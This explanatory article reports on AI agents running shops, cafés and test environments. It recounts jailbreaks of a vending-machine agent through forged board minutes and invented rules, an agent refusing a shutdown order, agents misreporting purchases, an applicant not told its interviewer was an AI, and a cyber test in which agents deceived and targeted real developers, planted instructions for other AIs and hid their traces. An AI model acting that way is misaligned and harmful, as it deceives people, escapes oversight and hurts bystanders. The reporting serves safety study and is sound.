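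On The Cognitive Revolution, the founders disagreed about how much realism they were losing. Lukas Petersson suggested that a machine in an AI company's office was probably less realistic than the simulation. Backlund doubted it, because people will try to mess with any AI they can chat to. Petersson replied that most people would not try if nobody told them an AI was in charge. Both can be right, since Backlund's view fits shops that advertise their AI manager and Petersson was describing shops that don't. A worker at Andon Labs' San Francisco store, which does, has since told Sources that customers constantly try to haggle with the AI. But few of those customers are likely to put in as much effort as the AI researchers did. Backlund noticed that Claude usually resisted a trick of one or two messages but always gave in to a story built up over ten or more.

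Human checks kept most of these tricks from having any effect outside the office. One customer, pretending to have a budget of $1 million, asked an agent to find new algorithms for processing language. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing some, but a person at Andon Labs read it and stopped it from being sent. Willison later wanted the same safeguard for the Stockholm café, and Backlund named email as the first place he would put a human check.

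At one site, customers made a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and used it to persuade the agent to sell Apple laptops for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to complete every purchase. Andon Labs planned to keep people involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its own controls could withstand such attacks.

By June 2026 the agents at Anthropic were placing orders on Amazon themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash had ordered Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius was already at the checkout, did not see the message in time, and bought it.

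### The Wall Street Journal's machine

As Anthropic's staff lost interest in fooling Claudius, the company looked for other people to try it. In mid-November 2025 the columnist Joanna Stern agreed to host a machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom. She described the result in an article that To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touchscreen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it herself and recorded what was inside, and customers were trusted to pay.

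Claudius began with $1,000 and could make single purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. At first, the machine ran on the older version from Project Vend's first phase, which was strict while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

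Around the same time, Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt. The newsroom kept the fish but returned the console. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so if the limit held, a person must have approved the order. Human review stopped the MIT email, but the reviewers seem to have been more lenient here, where the point was to see what would go wrong.

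After a week Anthropic switched to the newer setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It held out for a while, but Long then produced a forged document claiming the shop was a public-benefit corporation devoted to the staff's enjoyment, along with fake minutes in which its board suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to Cash, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

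Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the agent might have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude, which makes the result a poor guide to them. He also praised the journalists as exceptionally eloquent testers.

Reporters at Fortune had less success manipulating a newer Andon Labs agent in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 of them tried to corrupt it while it bought supplies for a conference, and that it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and rushed to order everything the night before the event. It also refused when a member of staff told it to shut itself down and hand over to a person. An agent that obeyed any customer who told it to stop would be easy to sabotage, though refusing its operators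 would be more concerning.

### What the customers knew and could refuse

The people who used these shops knew more about the test than almost anyone in the later tests. Anthropic's employees knew that their company's model was in charge, and the journalists who forged board minutes clearly knew it too. Most of them treated the shop as a game, and Lukas Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the machines were a source of inside jokes at every company that had one.

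Refusing was also easy. An Anthropic employee who did not want to take part could get a free Coke Zero from the next fridge. Employees can feel pressure to join a study that their employer runs, but a manager seems unlikely to notice or care whether someone bought snacks from Claudius.

Customers may have known little about what happened to their messages. Andon Labs read nearly all of them, had language models search them for misconduct, and published excerpts. It changed or removed customers' names in its report, whereas Anthropic left in Mihir's first name, perhaps with his permission. None of the three company accounts mentions consent or an ethics review, or describes what customers were told about who would read their conversations. Customers may still have been asked. A notice in the Slack channel would have covered most of this, and a company writing about an office shop might not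 think to mention one.

Stern's article is clearer about her own agreement than about her colleagues'. In To Vima's version, she cheerfully accepts Anthropic's invitation and opens the channel to the newsroom, but she does not say what the others learned before they joined. The harm to them was slight. One journalist spent part of a morning searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left for her.

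The MIT staff who would have received the agent's email had not agreed to take part in the test and did not know about the vending machine. Their only protection was a person at Andon Labs who read the message before it could be sent.

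## A shop and a café open to the public

By early 2026 Andon Labs had decided that running office vending machines was "too easy" for the leading AI models, as it wrote in a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. That April it opened Andon Market in San Francisco and Andon Café in Stockholm, each with its own AI manager. Both are open to the public, and both needed staff, whom the agents recruited.

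### Two leases and two budgets

Andon Market is at 2102 Union Street, in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna chose the stock of candles, prints, games and books, which includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a warning about powerful AI. It also designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural.

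Lukas Petersson said in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* that the café was meant to add "European bureaucracy" to the experiment. Its agent, Mona, received gentler instructions. According to an AP story that PBS republished as *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, the team told Mona to aim for a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained a food permit and opened accounts with wholesalers.

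| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Luna | Mona |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, probably Opus 4.8 by August | Google's Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | More than $21,000 |
| How the agent acts | Card, email, phone line, internet, security cameras | Email, online forms, wholesale accounts, phone interviews |
| What people do | Greet customers, restock shelves, carry out a dismissal | Make and serve food and drink |
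| Early sales | About $2,000 by 23 April | More than $5,700 by early May |
| Money left | $61,200 in August | Less than $5,000 in early May |

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, put the rent at about $7,500 a month. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* is the source for the August balance and also reports that Lukas Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's lenient management. A more ordinary explanation is rent. Four months of it comes to about $30,000, more than three-quarters of the $38,800 lost, and a stricter manager would have owed the same amount.

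Wages make the balance harder to explain. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that one worker was earning $24 an hour, without health benefits, when the newspaper visited in April. Two people working 40 hours a week at that rate would cost $1,920 a week, nearly as much as the shop had taken in by 23 April. If Luna's budget had to cover that payroll and the rent, the balance should have fallen much faster, unless sales picked up a lot. Andon Labs may be paying some of the bills itself, in which case we can infer little from the balance about whether the shop could support itself.

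The café's figures, from a version of AP's report that Daily Sabah published as *Meet Mona*, look worse. The café had spent at least $16,000 of its budget within about three weeks of opening, though some of that must have gone to setup. It was still open in the autumn, with fewer than ten purchases on most days, so Andon Labs has probably put in more money. An independent owner with those sales might well have had to close.

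The San Francisco shop was not busy either. In September a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, found no customers there and nothing useful to buy, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the agents do alone. Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the businesses have no human "decision-makers", only people who do the physical work. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, including ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule. When a tool breaks or Luna is unsure about strategy, it asks "the Board", presumably Andon Labs. The post replies to someone who had asked for logs that separate human decisions from the agent's. The request was sensible because an agent's description of its own work is weak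 evidence. Claudius, for example, described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened.

### Applicants

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed people itself, by phone according to The Next Web and over Google Meet according to RetailWire. The interviews lasted five to 15 minutes and Luna did most of the talking, so it couldn't learn much about the people it interviewed. It offered jobs to about half of the applicants.

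Few of these offers led to a job. Fortune reports two workers, both full-time, while Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) reports three, at least one of them part-time. So either Luna interviewed only a few people, or several turned it down.

Some computer science students applied because they were curious about the project, and Luna rejected them for lack of retail experience. That is a reasonable criterion for staffing a shop, but these students presumably knew what they were applying to, so they were better placed than most applicants to agree to an experiment.

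Reports disagree about when Luna told the other applicants that it was an AI. The Next Web writes that Luna did not always disclose this unless somebody asked directly, so it may sometimes have volunteered it. RetailWire writes that Luna refused to tell potential hires unless they asked, and calls this a possible ethics violation. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, reports that Luna stayed silent when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring someone. Only the recordings or transcripts could show which description is right.

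Luna's stated reason for leaving out the AI's role was that it was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones before they had read about the job. That might justify keeping it out of the first line of the listing, but not staying silent in the interview, when the applicant has already read the listing. Good applicants who would be put off by the AI's role would also presumably want to know about it before accepting the job.

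The Stockholm advert may have been more open. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak at first thought it was a joke, which makes most sense if it mentioned the AI.

### Staff

Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the job of Felix Johnson, the store lead, as greeting customers, restocking the shelves and making the place feel human. Luna sends instructions over Slack and can watch the shop through security cameras. Many shop workers have a camera over the till, but their managers rarely have time to watch the footage all day. An AI manager might have time, although Luna's later record of who arrived late suggests it was not watching closely.

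Luna's first staffing mistake, within a day of opening, left employees to cover at short notice, though accounts of it differ. The Next Web reports that Luna lost the rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. RetailWire, citing Business Insider, reports that Luna did not schedule anyone for opening day itself.

One part-time worker, who had been there from the start, told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had". He called his boss "a damn near non-entity" and worried that the shop did not make money. *Andon Market review*, a customer's account on iter.ca, also describes two employees with little to do. The customer overheard them discussing a staff handbook the AI had written and how to ship an order.

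Baristas at the Stockholm café receive messages at all hours and have to deal with whatever Mona, the AI agent managing the café, orders, according to Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini*. In the first week, Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were going off.

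The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Andon Labs' list of the items, quoted by Willison, includes 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. Bread caused more trouble than any of these. According to an AP story reprinted by INS MAG, Mona sometimes ordered far too much, and when it missed the bakeries' daily deadline, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

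Grzelczak, a barista, told AP that ordinary workers were "pretty much safe" from AI and that middle managers should worry. His confidence is understandable, since he has had to explain exploding eggs to his manager. But he was talking about being replaced by AI, and he could still lose his job if the café closed.

Only a few workers have spoken publicly, and they were still being paid by the business they described, which would normally be a reason to discount their praise. But the man in San Francisco was not flattering about his boss, and he had no obvious reason to pretend the job was easy.

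### Customers

Andon Market's website introduces Luna as an AI and calls the shop San Francisco's first AI-owned store. Passers-by had less information in April, when the New York Times found no sign on the front and nothing in the windows. Inside, there were no price tags, so customers had to ask for prices. According to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), nothing visible from the pavement shows that the Stockholm café has an AI manager.

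A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued that, in a proper experiment, nobody would know that an AI runs the shop, ideally not even the staff, because the novelty brings in customers. Secrecy would make sales a better measure of Luna's skill as a shopkeeper, but it would also take away people's chance to decide whether to take part in the test.

Buying something can be easy. The customer who wrote the iter.ca review found the tablet at the front clumsy, with dozens of items to scroll through. But Luna answered their questions well over a corded telephone, and they left with a purchase and a free sticker.

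John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs in June, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not accept cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo, because nobody had authorized staff to take payment. The two doctors then spent about two weeks emailing Luna. Its payment links failed, its instructions contradicted each other, and some of their messages got no reply. The mugs eventually arrived, but they were broken.

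They concluded that an AI can be capable without being reliable. One order can't show how often Luna fails customers, and most people would have given up long before the second week. But the first failure had more to do with how the shop was organised than with Luna's abilities. A technical fault left a human employee unable to sell the goods, whereas in most shops the person at the counter can sell a mug while the manager is away. Letting staff take payments would have fixed this without a better model.

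Luna was also unreliable about its own stock. It claimed that the shop sold tea when it did not, according to an NBC News report cited by RetailWire. It later told Sherwood News that tea was among its more profitable lines, with margins of 30% to 40%. The shop may have started selling tea by then, but the two accounts give little reason to trust the margins without checking the shelves. Luna's arithmetic was sound for a tungsten cube that cost $162, which it priced at $225 for a margin of 28%, whereas Claudius had priced tungsten cubes below cost.

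Another order was for 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom. Luna put the other 999 on the shop floor.

### Suppliers, artists and the police

When Luna looked for someone to paint the shopfront, it chose a person in Afghanistan. It had apparently failed to get past the first few entries in a list of locations on Yelp, a site for finding local businesses. The mistake did less harm than Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails to suppliers.

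Local artists may have more to lose than the wholesalers do. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop sells some of their work on consignment, which means the artist is paid only when a piece sells. It named Stef Ho, who makes ceramic bowls and frogs, as an example. Unlike a candle maker who sells to the shop outright, a ceramicist whose bowls sit unsold there earns nothing from them and cannot sell them elsewhere in the meantime. The artists could see that an AI ran the shop, and many small galleries also have few customers, but Luna's mistakes can still reduce the income of people outside Andon Labs.

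In Stockholm, Mona applied for outdoor seating through an online police service that did not ask for BankID, the electronic identity Swedes use to sign in to many public services. Mona could therefore apply without a person first putting their own name to the application. The café eventually got its permit, although the police had sent back the sketch.

The missing identity check matters more than the poor drawing. Human applicants send in bad sketches too, but they usually have to spend time on them, which limits how many they send. An agent can produce another in seconds, while police staff still have to examine each one. Replying to Willison's objection, a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the police also can't bill a troublesome applicant for the wasted time, as a private supplier could.

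### How Andon Market dismissed a worker

In mid-August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, which the company believed was a first for an AI boss. According to the details it published, the process was slower and more human than the headlines suggested.

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring the worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then "disappeared" from the agent's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which reprints an article from Inc.

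The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, when nobody else was working, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals and did not comment on the other eleven. TechFeed also lists complaints about snacks bought on the company card, ignored instructions and unauthorised absences from the shop floor.

The Next Web reports that Luna issued increasingly firm warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but never took any contractual step. It is not clear whether any of the warnings was the formal written one that the handbook required.

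Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its own rules, and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and at first proposed a formal warning. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. People at Andon Labs reviewed and approved the recommendation. Luna advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person delivered it.

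Luna only made a recommendation, which changed after its operators spoke to it again. Andon Labs was open about this, writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. Luna did not raise the matter, could not end the contract and did not speak to the worker about it, so it is an exaggeration to say that an AI fired someone.

The wording of that nudge makes the recommendation hard to interpret. When an owner asks whether an employee is really the right fit, most managers understand which answer the owner expects. The Claude models that ran Andon Labs' earlier shops agreed far too readily with whoever was talking to them, and Luna may have done the same. Its first answer, a formal warning, was also closer to the handbook if the worker had never received one. But the worker's record was bad enough that a manager with no wish to please anyone could easily have reached the same conclusion.

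Andon Labs replayed the case with other models. The most advanced ones agreed with Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. This is useful, but it doesn't separate good judgement from obedience unless the company also varied the prompt. For example, it could ask the same leading question about a punctual employee. A model that still recommended dismissal would be following the hint. The experiment can use invented records, so nobody would have to lose a job.

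The replays also bear on the question of which model was managing the shop. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Next Web still named that model in August, but The Star and TechFeed both named Claude Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs had upgraded Luna in between, one model overlooked the lateness and another, also called Luna, recommended dismissal. The worker would then have been given a stricter manager without notice.

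The case gives little support to the fear that AI managers will be harsher than people. Lukas Petersson said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", and the record supports this. He was more worried about the future, warning that developers increasingly train models to pursue their goals ruthlessly.

But this kind of leniency can also be unfair to the worker. A worker whose manager ignores eleven late arrivals may reasonably think they don't matter. If the manager then rediscovers its rules and counts all 17, the worker has had less chance to improve than under a stricter manager. The worker might describe those months differently from the published accounts, which come from Andon Labs and from a colleague who told Pirate Wires that the worker had been unreliable and strange to work with.

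Luna made some important decisions on its own, including whom to hire and what to stock, so The Next Web went too far in concluding that every important decision so far had followed a human prompt. A fairer reading is that Luna readily starts things but seldom notices when something already under way has gone wrong. According to TechFeed's summary, Andon Labs gives a similar explanation, saying that current agents follow direct instructions well but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act on their own initiative.

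### What Andon Labs promises its staff

In its launch post, Andon Labs promised the San Francisco staff formal employment, guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections. It called the shop "a controlled experiment" and said the staff were not at risk. Fortune reports that the company also promised that no one's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, and ended that promise with the words "For now."

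Guaranteed pay protects workers if an agent forgets the payroll or spends the wages on something else, but it doesn't protect them from dismissal. The relevant safeguard in August was human review. Andon Labs kept its promise to provide it, and people read Luna's recommendation before acting on it. But they worked for the company that had asked whether the worker was the right fit and pressed Luna for a decision, so they were unlikely to overrule it. A reviewer who had taken no part in that exchange would have been a stronger check.

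According to The Next Web, Lukas Petersson also said that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that he did not think the dismissal was one. The company therefore decides what counts as unethical while also trying to find out how the agent behaves. These aims conflicted in the job interviews. Luna's silence about being an AI was one of the findings in Andon Labs' launch post. Correcting Luna before the first call would have been better for the applicants, but the company would have learned less about this behavior.

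Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the café in Sweden had passed a labour inspection, which he considered one of the project's most striking moments. That is reassuring, although the account comes from the company and not the inspectors.

An entry in an OECD incident database, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), seems to contradict him. The explanation of its label states that the café has directly led to violations of labour rights, but its summary states that no direct harm has yet occurred. Software generates these entries from news reports, so this one is no reason to doubt the inspection. The baristas' complaint about messages at all hours deserves more weight, and the inspection result resolves it only if the inspectors knew about the messages.

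## Tests that reached strangers over the internet

Mona contacted bakeries and police clerks in Stockholm because a café needed bread and a permit. An agent with internet access can also reach people who have no dealings with its operators. AI Village deliberately gives its agents access to the open internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected its agents to stay inside a simulated network during a July 2026 test, but they targeted strangers.

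### AI Village and its emails

Sage, a non-profit, has run AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents in a group chat, with the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. They had raised $1,984 by late September, according to Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*. The agents now usually get a new goal each Monday, such as organising an event or competing to sell merchandise.

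Each agent has its own computer, Google account and email address. About every 40 actions, it writes notes for itself and starts afresh from them. Co-creator Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that staff send only one to four steering messages a week because they want to see what the agents do unaided. At first, viewers could also choose to take part by writing in the chat, where they helped the agents, distracted them and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to viewers after August 2025, when the agents could manage without help. The agents could still write to people who had not chosen to take part.

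In two weeks that autumn, four Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Shoshannah Tekofsky described the emails that November in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post on AI Village's blog. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quotes her finding that most of them contained factual errors, inventions or possibly lies. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so most of the emails presumably reached nobody.

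A newer model soon removed that accidental protection. On Christmas Day the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank famous programmers. Within half an hour it had emailed Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, whose real address it had found online. It used Gmail's ordinary buttons, needed several sessions to finish the message to Pike, and then checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The log entries that Willison published don't show it considering whether Pike would want the email. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked The Carpentries, an educational non-profit, and added that no reply was needed.

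The email to Pike said it came from an AI system, which was a clearer disclosure than some of Luna's job applicants got. It also warned that all conversations with the system are published online by default, so anyone who wrote back to complain could have had their message published. Sage has since offered researchers more than a year of transcripts.

Pike's furious reply on the social network Bluesky was mostly about the AI industry. He objected to its spending, to its effect on the planet and society, and to then being thanked by a machine for simpler software. Binksmith responded that the emails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time. That fairly answers part of Willison's complaint but barely addresses Pike's, which didn't depend on how long the email took to read. Willison also saw people blaming Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment, because the sender's name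 was "Claude Opus 4.5".

Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have done so earlier, when agents with the goal of reducing poverty began writing to organisations. Willison at first thought closing the agents' email accounts would work better than an instruction, but changed his mind when he realised that an agent with a whole computer could sign up for a free account elsewhere.

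By June 2026 Sage had a stricter rule. Before an agent contacts a person or posts on a site meant for people, it must send staff the recipient and the text. Staff approve the message only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient, because the agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

This should stop most thank-you notes, but staff still have to guess what a stranger would value. A charity might welcome an offer of help and still object to being part of an experiment. Checking could also become a lot of work, since four agents produced those 300 emails and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* counts 27 agents in the Village, running eight hours a day.

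### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

AISI tests advanced AI models, partly to find out how much they could help with a cyberattack. In July 2026 it was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total.

The agents worked in virtual machines, which kept them away from AISI's other systems. But AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these choices as common practice in the field.

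In ten runs, agents went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, which comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
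| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. Most of its 17 out-of-bounds actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they are weaker evidence of a general tendency than 17 separate incidents would be.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project, to which anyone can propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent individuals messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted instructions for other people's AI systems to find. On the site that hosts the project, one agent left public offers of help for other agents attempting the same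 challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse effects. Andon Labs' own staff stopped the email to MIT, but the people who stopped AISI's agent were its targets and did not know they were in a test. The finding of no harm also leaves out the time they spent and how it feels to learn that the people pressing them were invented by software.

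#### Stopping the test

AISI had no monitoring for watching the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI responded quickly to the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so for up to three days nobody there had been watching for it.

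Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity on its platform. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It then looked for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

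AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, but the two were still settling its scope in August. METR had published no findings on the incident by early December 2026. The detailed investigations so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, whose model produced most of the behaviour. Both have been open about their failures, but each has an interest in how the blame is divided. METR (2026) had also scanned its own evaluations by the end of August and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

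#### Whether the agent knew that the people were real

AISI's August report left this open. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, which was correct in these recreations, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

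Evaluation awareness may have made the model behave worse here, because suspecting a simulation gave it a reason to treat strangers as if they weren't real. Testers have encouraged this suspicion to some extent by filling their simulations with realistic companies and people, which makes a target's realism poor evidence that it is real.

The set-up also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into believing that it could solve the challenge only by going outside it. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argued that calling such agents rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident.

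Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers AISI's experiment reasonable. But he sees a persistent problem in the models, because agents from several developers have used methods their operators had not authorised. The evidence partly supports both views. AISI chose permissive conditions, but in some runs the agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

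### Holes in the boundary

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, but the causes differed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of their isolated environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. NPR (2026) reported that the testing firm Irregular had set up the leaky environments for both Anthropic and Meta. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failure common to all of them was a lack of monitoring.

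People and organisations can be drawn into such a test without finding out. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had managed to contact two of the three organisations affected by its first known incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and it later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. According to a report linked by Willison, Google confirmed in the autumn that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May.

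Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs, a tiny share of its total, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of twelve. This difference does not show that AISI was more careless, because most of Anthropic's runs probably had no working route to the internet, while AISI's figure comes from a single hard evaluation in which every agent had one. The comparison suggests that, for tests like these, Anthropic's low overall rate depended heavily on the boundary between the agents and the internet, and much less on the models' restraint.

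Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still too high for a maintainer to rely on these models.

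A sandbox therefore protects bystanders only as well as its boundary holds, and testers often open that boundary to make a test realistic. AISI wanted its agents to have the tools and access of a real attacker. It now plans finer network controls and will require a reason for granting any internet access. Letting agents download software but not post or send anything would preserve much of the realism, but it would prevent testers from seeing how well a model can deceive people, which real attackers also do. Testers could study deception with simulated maintainers, though more convincing simulations could make a model more likely to mistake real people for simulated ones.

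Live monitoring, another of AISI's changes, could catch an agent that gets through. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the new ones that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks where messages are going would be harder to mislead than one that relies on the agent's account of its actions.

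AI Village can less easily keep its agents from contacting outsiders, because organising a real event requires writing to people. Its main safeguard is a staff member who reads each request. This works only as long as the agents keep submitting requests, since they can still open a browser and write to anyone.

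## Randomised field experiments and the economists' debate about consent

A randomised field experiment has a comparison group, which none of the AI-run shops had. Researchers randomly assign people to deal with either an AI or a human, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups' results differ by more than chance can explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

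Random assignment makes groups comparable only when they are large. If an AI runs one shop and a person runs another, the result might well depend on which shop is on the better street. Economists therefore prefer to randomise things that happen thousands of times, such as job interviews.

Without randomisation, people can badly misjudge what AI does for them. In a 2025 experiment, METR gathered 246 tasks from the open-source projects of 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Newer models are far better at programming, so the 19% is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to be careful when an owner says an AI manager has improved the business.

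### From the laboratory to the field

Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, name six features that determine how close an experiment is to real life: who the subjects are, what they already know, what goods they handle, what task or trading rules they follow, what they can gain or lose, and where they do it. They also dispute the idea that a laboratory always gives the researcher more control, because people given an unfamiliar task will guess at its purpose, and the researcher can't control those guesses.

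Economists use these features to sort experiments into four types, three of which take place in the field in some sense (Levitt and List, 2009). The table gives an example of how each type could test an AI recruiter.

| Type | Example | Do subjects know? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Students answer an AI's questions about an invented job | Yes |
| Artefactual field experiment | Real job seekers do the same exercise | Yes |
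| Framed field experiment | Applicants for a real job agree to a study of AI interviews | Yes |
| Natural field experiment | Applicants for a real job talk to an AI or a person and never hear of a study | No |

The choice of subjects can change the result. *Types of experiments* describes a framed experiment in which List gave traders at a sports-card show a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap. Inexperienced traders were reluctant to give up what they already had, as prospect theory predicts, but traders with long market experience were not. A laboratory experiment on students would probably have shown only the reluctance.

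The settings become more realistic down the table, but only natural field experiments are hidden from their subjects. A framed field experiment can use the same applicants, jobs and interviews as a natural one. So the debate about consent is mostly about what researchers gain by hiding the study, and whether that gain justifies hiding it.

### An AI that interviews job applicants

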